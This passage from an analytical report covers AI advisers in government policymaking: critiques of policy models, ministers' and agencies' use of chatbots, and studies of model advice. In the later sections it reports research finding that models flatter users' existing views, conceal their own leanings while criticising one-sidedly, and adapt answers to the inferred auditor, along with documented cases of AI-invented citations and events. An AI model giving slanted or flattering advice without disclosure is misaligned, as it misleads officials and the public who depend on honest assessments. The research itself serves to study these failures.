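where $m$ is the error from what the model leaves out and each $s$ is the uncertainty in one of its factors. A simple model has a single factor, the share of similar people who found work in the past. It ignores childcare and travel costs, which makes its estimate 15% too high. A detailed model includes both, but the ministry has poor data on them.

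| Model | Error from omissions | Uncertainty in each factor | Typical error | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 15% | 10% | 18% | 1,800 |
| Detailed, with poor data | 0% | 10%, 15%, 20% | 27% | 2,700 |
| Detailed, after a good survey | 0% | 10%, 5%, 5% | 12% | 1,200 |

The detailed model is more realistic, but its estimate is worse until the ministry pays for a survey. With the simple model, an analyst who knows only about its one uncertain factor will report a margin of 10%, when the real error is nearly twice that. The detailed model's wide margin at least lets the minister see how uncertain the estimate is.

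Saltelli and colleagues cite weather forecasting as their best example of modelling that serves society. Weather models are also among the most complicated, so complexity cannot be the whole problem with policy models. Forecasters have compared millions of predictions with the weather that followed and used the results to correct their models. A ministry that changes a benefit threshold once a decade gets very few chances to test and correct its models this way.

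The manifesto therefore recommends that modellers vary everything uncertain at once and publish the range of results. Three of its authors did this for forecasts of how much farmland the world will irrigate, and the highest estimate was more than five times the lowest. Imperial College's headline figure of 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 had a range of 410,000 to 550,000 even when the modellers varied just one parameter.

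### Model land and humility

A range of results still depends on the model being roughly right. In *Escape from Model Land* (2022), the statistician Erica Thompson describes "model land" as a place where all of a model's assumptions are true. A 95% probability calculated there may mean very little in the real world. Thompson sees two ways out, which are to compare predictions with what happens, as weather forecasters do, or to have experts judge how the model differs from the world. A ministry can often manage only the second, which brings back the personal judgement that, on Porter's account, officials had used numbers to avoid. Thompson would still use models, but recommends consulting several built by people with different backgrounds.

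Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and politics, goes further in a 2003 article on "technologies of humility", arguing that methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis overstate what experts know and end political debate too early. She wants governments to ask how they have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how society will learn from the results. In the benefit example, claimants would help define the problem before anyone estimated an employment effect.

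Jasanoff's questions are good, but answering them will not produce the threshold that the minister has to choose. Wider participation can also favour organisations that can afford to attend meetings. Jasanoff meant her questions to accompany predictive methods rather than replace them, so her position is fairly close to that of the more careful modellers. Saltelli and colleagues object to politicians who "offload accountability" to a model, but they too say they are not calling for an end to quantification.

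### Explicit models and unstated hunches

A minister who believes that a stricter threshold will push people into work is also using a model. It includes assumptions about jobs, wages and human behaviour, but nobody can change one of those assumptions and rerun the model. Keepin could test the energy models because the institute had published a 570-page volume of documentation and its energy group made the computer printouts available. The institute even issued his attack as one of its own working papers. The strongest argument for explicit models is that people can find out what is wrong with them. Critics who compare models with the truth tend to overlook this; they should compare them with whatever the government would have used instead.

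In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), Laura Gilbert, who used to run the data science team at 10 Downing Street, argues for using AI to improve policymaking. She says that she more than once saw "four blokes from the same school" make policy there overnight, over pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning. In her view, when policies fail, it is nearly always because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws.

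One of Gilbert's examples is an instruction in April 2022 that prison staff in England and Wales stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources said the softer language had damaged public confidence, but she could find no polling on the subject. She presumes the decision-makers had not read the 60 years of research on how labels affect offenders. That research is mixed, and she found no study showing that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. An AI adviser could plausibly have summarised all this in a few minutes, at almost no cost.

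Her other main example fits her argument less well. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice hired 21 private companies to supervise low- and medium-risk offenders, and paid them partly according to how many reoffended. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. Instead, the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. But Gilbert also says that the ministry went ahead without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff. The ministry ignored the people who raised the problems, and it would have ignored an AI adviser too.

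The forecast of £10.4 billion also shows that an explicit number does not guarantee scrutiny. The Corps of Engineers had to defend its figures because railways and electricity companies had the money to challenge them. Probationers and benefit claimants rarely have anyone with such resources to challenge figures on their behalf.

Gilbert's evidence consists of failures she chose and meetings she remembers, so it cannot show how often officials make policy this way. Her examples still make perfection an unreasonable standard for AI advice. If the alternative is a decision made by four people over a pizza, an AI adviser that only lists the obvious objections might be an improvement.

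### Which critiques apply to language models

Keepin's critique applies to language models almost unchanged. An official who asks how many people a stricter threshold "will encourage into work" has already supplied part of the answer by assuming that it will encourage some. Keepin's method also applies, because it needs only inputs and outputs. An auditor can change the assumption in the question and see whether the estimate changes. However, a language model's training text is also an input, and an auditor cannot list everything in it the way Keepin listed the ceilings on coal and oil.

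Borrowed authority may be a bigger problem with language models than it was with older models. Porter's accountants and engineers gained credibility by giving up discretion and following rules that outsiders could check. A language model can sound as impersonal without following any published rule, so a minister who relies on one can appear objective without being bound by such rules. Meadows recalls in *Computer Modeling* that her group got a call from a woman who had heard they had a model of the world and wanted to ask it where she could find her dog. That mistake was easy to spot because the model had no output about dogs, whereas a language model can answer nearly any question fluently, even without good evidence.

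The argument about complexity changes more for language models. They have billions of parameters, and larger ones have generally made better predictions, which seems to contradict the uncertainty cascade. As with weather models, this is probably because developers fit the parameters to vast amounts of data, in this case text, and can check the predictions against it. But these checks test how well a model predicts the next word, and doing that well does not guarantee a good estimate of how many claimants will find work. Saltelli and colleagues recommend varying all the uncertain assumptions together, but a critic cannot do this with a language model because it has no equations that set them out. The critic can ask the model to state its assumptions and then vary those, but cannot know whether they produced the estimate.

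Some of the older complaints are much weaker now. Lee's planners needed costly data and programmers before they could use their models, whereas an official can question a language model immediately in ordinary English. Keepin took about two years to publish his critique of the energy study, but a minister can ask an AI adviser for the best case against its own recommendation and have it within a minute. No earlier policy model could do this. The AI's objections may miss the same problems as its original advice, so they cannot replace a critic like Keepin. Someone also has to ask for them, and a small group that has already settled on a policy may ask only for help announcing it.

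## Observed use of AI advice in government

Some governments announce that they have an AI adviser but rarely publish its advice. Most of what outsiders know about AI in policymaking comes from leaks, ministers' remarks, freedom of information requests and embarrassing mistakes.

### Advisers with an official role

The United Arab Emirates seems to have gone furthest in giving AI a formal place in government. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, analyse their decisions in real time and give technical advice.

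On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved a more specific system. Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* describes 32 specialised AI assistants that assess the effects of policies and laws, review what other countries do and make recommendations. It is unclear whether this system is the advisory member promised for January, part of it or a replacement for it.

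The UAE's AI assistants examine policies, laws and programmes already before the Cabinet, according to 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات*. A ministry has normally framed the problem and chosen the options by then, so an adviser at this stage probably has less influence over either than one that officials consult at the start.

The government also wants to use AI assistants more widely. Al Bayan's *المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية يستعرض المرحلة الثانية* (2026) reports a meeting on 9 September about the second phase of a project to use them in public services, policymaking and decisions. The first phase focused on building skills and on listing and assessing the government's services and tasks. This suggests that much of the policy work had not yet begun, eight months after the date promised for the advisory member.

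A week later, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which governs the largest of the seven emirates, used an AI platform in a meeting for the first time. The council approved an expansion of the emirate's Liveability Strategy and a nurseries project. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) says that AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes". Testing that claim would require knowing what the platform recommended and what council members thought beforehand. No recommendation from any of the UAE's systems seems to be public, nor does any case of ministers rejecting one.

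Albania's "AI minister", Diella, is more famous but less relevant to strategic decisions. Its job is public procurement, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland. Awarding a contract is an individual decision about a firm, and a losing bidder knows about it and has a reason to challenge it.

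### Drafting American transport rules with Gemini

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica based its report on internal records and interviews with six employees. The department's rules cover matters such as aircraft safety, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

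More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. He asked the audience for a topic, entered some keywords and got a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, which is how an American agency announces a rule it wants to adopt. But the document appeared to lack the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

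According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a draft rule to go from idea to ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, and added that the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. Gemini would take about 20 minutes of the 30 days, leaving staff most of a month to correct its text. However, the department had fewer people to correct it, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

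One employee recalled the presenter calling most of a regulation's preamble "word salad". This view is risky for an agency because the preamble contains the reasons that American judges examine if somebody challenges the rule. If Gemini writes a plausible justification that no official had in mind, the court will be reviewing an argument that played no part in the decision.

The records are good evidence that the plan existed, but the evidence that anyone had carried it out is weaker. A single employee who had been briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Zerzan called the department the first agency "fully enabled" to draft rules with AI, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". It is unclear how far the department has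 gone since then. The public could comment on the text of a published proposal, but the proposal would not necessarily show which passages came from Gemini or what officials had asked for.

### Ministers describing their own use

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for a chatbot, and his spokesman said Kristersson did not enter sensitive information. Asking for the opposite view is one of the better uses of an AI adviser, since it may raise objections that loyal staff would not. It is not publicly known whether an answer ever changed his mind.

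The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool, which he did not name, on the "active pension" law, which gives a tax break to people who keep working after retirement age. He said it was "astonishing what the AI offered, even down to specific wording". He described the pension as a project that the government had decided on, so the AI probably did not suggest the policy, but it could have affected the details.

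Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has given the fullest description of how a government official uses AI advice. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unstructured ideas and asks it to organise them and add two or three more. Then he thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times.

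AlgorithmWatch asked the digital ministry for the prompts its minister had written in his official capacity. The ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. That could be true if he regards his chatbot conversations as private thinking, but a digital minister's thoughts about digital policy are hard to separate from his job. If other ministries accept the same distinction, information requests will miss the conversations most likely to influence a minister. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellor's office had not replied when AlgorithmWatch published its findings.

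Wildberger's method is especially relevant to oversight because he asks the chatbot for additional ideas. A chatbot that adds two options to his list may influence him more than one that corrects his grammar. He discusses the list with his officials after four or five rounds, and by then even he may not remember which ideas were his.

Ministers choose what to tell journalists about their use of AI, so these accounts are not a fair sample. A digital minister may want to appear enthusiastic about new technology, while a minister with sceptical voters has a reason to say nothing.

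### Freedom of information requests

In March 2025, the magazine *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. They contained seven questions, including which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK were so slow to adopt AI.

The podcast question is harmless. The question about businesses is closer to policy advice, because the answer frames a problem. But Kyle could have read a similar list in a newspaper, and his department said ChatGPT did not replace advice from officials.

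The release set a limited precedent. AlgorithmWatch reports that the British government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious", and the group found no comparable release in Germany or Switzerland. So few real prompts from officials are public that the group had to write its own to test how chatbots respond to them.

Britain's Ministry of Defence probably could not answer a broad request about its use of AI even if it wanted to. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, November 2026) reported that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. This is a reasonable way to catch a false statistic in a draft, since the person who requested the draft may know the subject. But it does not show how many of the ministry's policy papers relied on AI, or whether the same mistake appeared in several of them.

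According to UK Defence Journal's *Britain using AI strengthen forces through greater mass*, the defence minister Maria Eagle told parliament that the UK Ministry of Defence was trialling generative AI partly to "accelerate policy work". The ministry had also used AI on its most important recent policy document, the Strategic Defence Review. In October 2024 another minister, Luke Pollard, said that AI was helping the review team analyse more than 8,000 responses, totalling over 2.2 million words. Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome* quotes him as calling AI an enabler and not a replacement for human judgement.

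At 250 words a minute, one person could read all of that text in about 147 hours, or four working weeks. The ministry could therefore have checked the AI's summary against a full human reading at little cost compared with the sums a defence review affects. Pollard said panels would also challenge the submissions. This could expose weak arguments but might not reveal a minority view the summary had left out.

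Other public bodies have refused for different reasons. The Scottish Government declined to give details of its AI contracts and spending because the information was spread across departments, and collecting it would have cost more than the £600 limit in Scottish law. The National Archives, which preserves the British government's records, would not name the AI tools it uses because doing so might help criminals attack its systems. This security argument has some force for a detailed list of software versions but is much weaker for the name of a common office chatbot.

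*Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish departments told the *Irish Examiner* in August 2026 that civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or journalists. Officials could evade this ban by copying text from a chatbot on a personal phone. The ban also doesn't cover what departments tell ministers, which is where an AI adviser has its main influence.

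Members of parliament can ask questions too, but they often learn little more than the public does. AlgorithmWatch found that when the German party Die Linke asked about AI in the federal government, the government mostly pointed to already published material in its October 2025 reply.

### Invented sources and a suspicious formula

Mistakes in a report sometimes reveal undisclosed use of AI. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report examined the computer system that penalises people who miss appointments or break other conditions of their unemployment benefits. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to academic works that did not exist. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt, a government scheme that unlawfully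 claimed debts from people who had received benefits.

A corrected version in October disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model, and the company agreed to repay its final instalment. Deloitte did not say that AI had caused the errors. The employment department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. The recommendations may still be right, since a claim can be true even if the study cited for it does not exist. But that study cannot have been the source of the evidence, so readers have good reason to ask where the claim came from.

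In May 2025, a commission led by the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not seem to exist. *The Washington Post* then found web addresses in the report's references containing a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and issued a corrected version. The marker is strong evidence that somebody used an OpenAI product to find or format references, but it does not show that AI wrote the report's arguments.

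The case most directly linked to a decision comes from English policing. In October 2025 a safety group led by Birmingham's council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The police had cited trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, and he retired a few days later.

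In all three cases somebody could check a specific claim and find it false, but an omission leaves no claim to check. As models invent fewer references, false claims will also become a worse guide to how often officials use AI. Even now, the absence of fake footnotes in a report is no evidence that people wrote it.

The claim that a chatbot designed American trade policy rests on weaker evidence. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on most of the world, including very high ones on some extremely poor countries. Observers soon worked out that the rates followed a simple formula, roughly

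$$t_i = \max\left(10\%,\ \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{m_i - x_i}{m_i}\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the value of goods the United States imports from country $i$ and $x_i$ is the value it exports there. For example, it imported about $28 billion of goods from Indonesia and had a deficit of about $18 billion. The deficit was 64% of imports, so the tariff was 32%. A poor country that sells clothes to Americans but can't afford to buy much from them gets a high rate.

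When asked how to set tariffs that would remove trade deficits, several chatbots gave much the same formula as officials used, with a warning that it was too simple. This resemblance does not show that officials had asked a chatbot. Dividing the deficit by imports is an obvious calculation for anyone who wants a tariff rate from trade figures alone, and some of the prompts posted online had asked for an easy method, so the officials and the chatbots could have arrived at it separately. AlgorithmWatch repeats the story but calls it "admittedly unprovable". The claim remains unproven without drafts or chat records, which could settle it.

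### Canada's AI register

Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, which came from 42 institutions. Employees were the intended users of about 350 of them (86.3%), which suggests that government AI is not mostly chatbots for the public or software that decides claims.

Many of the 350 systems translate, transcribe, search documents or detect cyberattacks rather than advise on policy, and 44% of all the systems in the register were still in development. Some come close to being AI advisers. Several departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot built by the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, and other tools let staff summarise documents or ask questions about them. Das and colleagues argue that such tools shift an official's job from interpreting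 material to verifying an interpretation, which may narrow the range of perspectives in policy analysis. This is plausible, but their study could not test it because they examined the register and did not observe anyone using the tools.

The researchers first counted the entries by features such as users, developer and stage of development. They then coded the descriptions using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms, which covers the technology, the bureaucracy around it and human judgement. One researcher did the initial coding and resolved doubtful cases with three colleagues. They did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so their counts are more reliable than their judgements about how an entry portrays uncertainty or discretion.

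The main finding is that entries describe tools in some detail but rarely how people work with them. The table applies this finding to the benefit ministry's adviser, as if the ministry had listed it in a register like Canada's.

| What an inquiry would want to know | What the register would probably contain |
|---|---|
| Who built the adviser, and who uses it | The developer, the vendor and the main group of users |
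| What information it draws on | A short description, although 24.4% of entries do not specify their data |
| How often it is wrong | Usually little, and in many entries no mention of uncertainty |
| How officials learned to use and check it | Rarely anything |
| Whether it supplied the employment estimate | Nothing, because entries describe systems and not particular uses |

The register also has gaps. Most of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies do not appear in it, though some may have no AI to report. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa applications, is not listed under that name despite years of public controversy. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it could appear under another name, but an ordinary applicant is unlikely to find it if specialists who know what to look for cannot.

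They conclude that such registers can make governments look accountable without making them so. This seems a little harsh on a first edition whose stated purposes included helping departments avoid duplicating tools. The register still lets a member of parliament ask a named department about a named system, which is impossible in countries that publish nothing. AlgorithmWatch reports that GovGPT, a chatbot for Swiss officials, has appeared repeatedly in the Swiss press but not on official websites.

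### Usage figures and surveys

Redbox, the British government's own chatbot, could summarise documents and present information in the format of a Cabinet note. In summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, an average of about five each. That is too few to suggest that most users had delegated their thinking to it, though a minority may have relied on it heavily.

By October the government was closing Redbox, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become free to many departments. The Cabinet Office moved to Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 civil servants. Anyone who investigates a briefing prepared with Redbox in summer 2025 will need messages from a service that no longer exists, and those messages may not have been kept.

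Registers and official usage figures leave out staff who use AI through a personal account. AlgorithmWatch borrows the term "shadow use" for generative AI that spreads through public administration without formal rules or oversight. Anonymous surveys are the best way to find it, because people may admit to use that their employer has not recorded. In a study published in early 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, surveyed 938 public service professionals and found that 22% used generative AI at work and 45% knew of its use in their area. But the respondents worked in health, education, social work and the emergency services, so the survey is weak evidence about the people who write briefings for ministers. It is also almost three years old, and much better models have since become part of ordinary office software.

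A survey of policy officials would need to cover what they use AI for as well as how often they use it. An official who corrects spelling with AI every day may be less influenced by it than one who once asked it for three options before a budget.

### Influence on decisions

The Birmingham football ban is the best documented of these cases, because investigators obtained the police's papers and MPs questioned those responsible. The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, found that the invented match was one of several inaccuracies. He concluded that the police had shown confirmation bias, looking for evidence to support the ban they already favoured and overstating the threat from Maccabi's supporters.

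If he is right, the police might well have recommended the same ban without Copilot. The invented match could still have influenced the safety group, which did not know it was false and may have found an apparent example from England especially persuasive. Whether it did depends on how the group would have responded to accurate advice, which the surviving papers cannot show.

Investigators know much less about the other cases. Kyle's questions are public, but there is no public record of a policy that followed from the answers. Wildberger has described his habits without any of his conversations becoming public. The evidence shows that ministers and officials use AI in policy work and that governments keep patchy records of this use. It does not show how much AI has changed any decision, and the cases are too few and unrepresentative to show how often AI changes decisions.

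## Tests of how AI models advise on policy

Governments publish very little of the advice they get from AI, but researchers can ask the same models policy questions. They can ask a question many times, change one detail and see whether the answer changes, which would be hard to do with a human adviser.

### One question asked in four ways

The test closest to an ordinary request for advice is *Advising or Convincing?*, from November 2026. Pradhan and colleagues gave six models 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers. Fifty questions were about public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The others covered moral dilemmas, etiquette, software engineering and how far people should trust AI. The researchers asked each question in four ways:

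- In the forced choice, the model had to pick one of the two answers. The researchers did this six times and treated the model's usual pick as its own side.
- For advocacy, the model had to write the strongest argument for an answer that the user named.
- In the hypothetical version, someone had asked the user the question, and the user leaned towards one answer and wanted help thinking it through.
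- In the advice version, the user also leaned towards one answer but had to make the decision personally.

A model's "own side" is the side it picks when forced to choose, whether or not it has anything like beliefs. Each request started a new conversation, so the forced choice could not affect later replies.

Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. They scored each one from −4, for full support of one answer, to +4, for full support of the other. The researchers averaged the two scores and then adjusted the signs so that a positive score always meant support for the model's own side. Each question therefore produced a pair of scores, from which they calculated two measures:

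$$\text{own influence} = \frac{s_{with} + s_{against}}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{ask influence} = \frac{s_{with} - s_{against}}{2}$$

Here $s_{with}$ is the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and $s_{against}$ is the score when the user leans towards the opposite side. Own influence measures how far the replies favour the model's side regardless of the user's view, and ask influence measures how far they shift towards the user's view.

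Grok 4.6's own position was against cancelling student debt. Its reply to a user who leaned towards cancellation began with "No" and scored +4, and its reply to a user who leaned against cancellation also scored +4. Own influence was therefore (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, and ask influence was (4 − 4) / 2 = 0. A model that supported both users might have scored −3 with the first and +3 with the second, which gives an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 3.

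### Results on public policy

The table shows the results for the public-policy questions in the hypothetical version. In the two columns of average scores, $s_{with}$ is own influence plus ask influence, and $s_{against}$ is own influence minus ask influence.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Average score, user leans the model's way | Average score, user leans the other way | Replies with no verdict |
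|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.9 | +0.1 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.3 | −2.7 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.1 | −2.6 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.9 | −2.6 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.7 | −0.6 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly supported whatever the user already thought. If an official in the benefit ministry told one of them that the minister leaned towards a stricter threshold, it would probably argue for one, and the same model would probably argue the opposite to an official who leaned the other way.

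Grok's replies favoured its own side much more. Pradhan and colleagues describe it as overriding the user, which fits the student debt question but is a little strong as a general description. When users leaned against Grok's side, it nearly always reached a verdict, but its average score was close to zero, so it must have supported some of these users and opposed others.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse usually set out considerations without reaching a verdict. That may suit a ministry that wants to see the trade-off and decide for itself. The two models' results in the table are almost identical, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on only 4%.

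All six models moved less with the user in the advice version than in the hypothetical one. Ask influence fell by about half a point on average across all subjects, while own influence stayed about the same. Pradhan and colleagues suggest the models moved less because the user in the advice version faces a real decision, but they did not test this explanation.

### Undisclosed positions

The judges' scores measure which side a reply favours, but not whether the user could tell that the model favoured one. Pradhan and colleagues therefore had two models check whether each reply criticised the user's position one-sidedly and whether it presented any view as the model's own. In the hypothetical version, 31% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly. Of those, 85% (about a quarter of all replies in that version) did not present any view as the model's own.

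Replies criticised the user's position 46% of the time when it conflicted with the model's own side, and 16% of the time when it matched. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its own view in 42% of its critical replies, while the other five models did so in 9% or fewer.

The 85% figure needs some care because it covers all five subjects and combines open and hidden disagreement. The models favoured their own side more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on public policy. A user who reads "No, governments should not cancel student debt" can see the disagreement, even if Grok does not call this its opinion. Disagreement is harder to notice, and more worrying in a briefing, when a reply seems balanced but puts all the serious problems on one side.

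When a model's parameters are public, researchers can look for a lean that its text does not show. Pradhan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes while it processes text. On policy questions, Ministral almost completely followed users' views, yet the probe identified the side the model itself favored with 88% accuracy, against 53% for a baseline. Changing those internal numbers reversed the advice in two of the three models they tested this way. They could not do the same with Grok, GPT or Claude, which were available only through their providers.

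### Why even-handedness tests miss the difference

Developers already test their models for political bias. Pradhan and colleagues cite a test that Anthropic published in November 2025, which scores a model on matched requests to argue for opposing sides. The advocacy version of Pradhan and colleagues' own test is similar, and all six models did very well on it. Ask influence averaged 3.87 out of 4 across all subjects, and own influence was close to zero.

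Advocacy tests check whether a model can argue for either side when told to. This ability helps a minister who asks for the best case against a policy. But when a minister asks for help with a decision, the model's advice also depends on how much weight it gives the minister's own view, and developers seem to have trained their models to handle this differently. Two models could therefore get the same score for even-handedness and give a minister opposite advice.

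A model may also adapt its answers to whoever seems to be testing it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that standard tests of political bias partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user seems to believe or want. In part of the study, the researchers took 30 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans and asked six models both for their own answer and for the answer the questioner wanted to hear. If a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking, a neutral-looking test may not predict what the model would tell a minister whose party it can identify.

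### Changing a name or a source

AlgorithmWatch tried prompts like those officials might write. In one, a policy analyst asked a model to answer emails from two German politicians' offices before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. Both offices wanted to know which position the evidence supported. The reply to Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD favoured strong regulation, while the reply to Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU favoured caution about sweeping regulation, both with medium confidence.

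AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the two emails also expressed opposite worries about regulation, and the prompt asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. Changing only the names would have been a cleaner test. The result is still bad for anyone who relies on such a briefing, because both replies presented their conclusion as an assessment of the evidence. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes sometimes made no difference.

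Its other example changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. A model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to KOF, an economic research institute in Zurich. The rating fell to 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Many people would find an argument more convincing if it came from a usual opponent, but the model's explanation was that the foundation was very unlikely to have said this. The doubt was justified, since the researchers had switched the source, but it should not have lowered the score for the argument itself.

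A larger experiment found a similar effect with countries. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked four models to rate two fairly technical proposals, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks, from 0 to 100. Each proposal stayed the same except for the country or bloc that supported it. GPT-5's ratings averaged 80.5 with American support, 66.6 with Chinese support and 63.2 with Russian support. Gemini's average fell from 85.0 with American support to 36.2 with Russian support. Ratings from DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, barely changed with the supporter.

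Chupilkin then asked for a short reason with each rating. DeepSeek's average for proposals with Russian support dropped from 81.0 to 47.8, while Gemini's rose from 36.2 to 52.2. An official who asks for a reason may therefore get a different judgement. Chupilkin ran each combination of model, proposal and supporter only ten times. Some of the penalty may be reasonable, because a government has grounds to ask who would control a shared security system. But nobody asked the models to judge the supporter, and an official who sees only the rating cannot tell that they did.

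### Dividing a social budget

A budget forces a model to make trade-offs that it could avoid in an essay. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 72 items in 12 areas. Each model did this six times per country, for a total of 48 budgets.

On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the Spanish budget. The study puts the usual European share at 40% to 45%. Under the prompt's $390 billion budget, pensions would get about $60 billion instead of roughly $166 billion. No government could suddenly cut already earned pensions by that much. Housing received about 8.7%, compared with a real share of around 2%.

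Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect public debate, where housing gets more attention than its share of spending would suggest. The layout of the task is another possible explanation. Pensions had 5 of the 72 items and housing had 7, so a model that divided the money equally among the items would give pensions 6.9% and housing 9.7%. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9%. The list also included education and the environment, which do not appear in the study's breakdown of real social spending, and this left less for everything else. Regrouping the items and running the test again would show how much the layout matters. If it matters a lot, the official who writes the list of budget items influences how the model divides the money, even if that official proposes no amounts.

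The models also differed in how they used information about each country. The prompt described, among other problems, Spain's underfunded long-term care and the more than two million refugees in Germany. Claude put pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek divided the budget almost the same way for both. Some answers also changed more than others when the models were asked repeatedly. Claude's share for Spanish pensions stayed between 24% and 26%, whereas DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7% to 24%, a variation that a ministry would miss if it asked only once.

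### Explaining Romanian bills

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* tests whether models can work out the reasons for a law. The researchers gave six models the changes in each of 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the most likely official explanation. Each model made five attempts per proposal, for a total of 450 texts. An AI judge scored each text from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the real explanatory memorandum.

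GPT-5-chat, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, and three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. All six models did best on standard bills, such as those that implement EU directives. They did worse on bills with a particular political history, such as one that reserved funds for a specific religious institution. For these bills, they gave plausible reasons that were not in the official memorandum. Claude Haiku usually identified the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates.

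The scores probably overstate how well the models advise. The judge never gave less than 3, and it tended to give longer texts higher marks. The three best models wrote roughly twice as much as the others, so length may explain part of their lead. An official memorandum is also a questionable standard for good advice, because it contains the reasons a government chose to publish. A model could score 5 by repeating a weak official argument that a good adviser would challenge.

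### Simulated international crises

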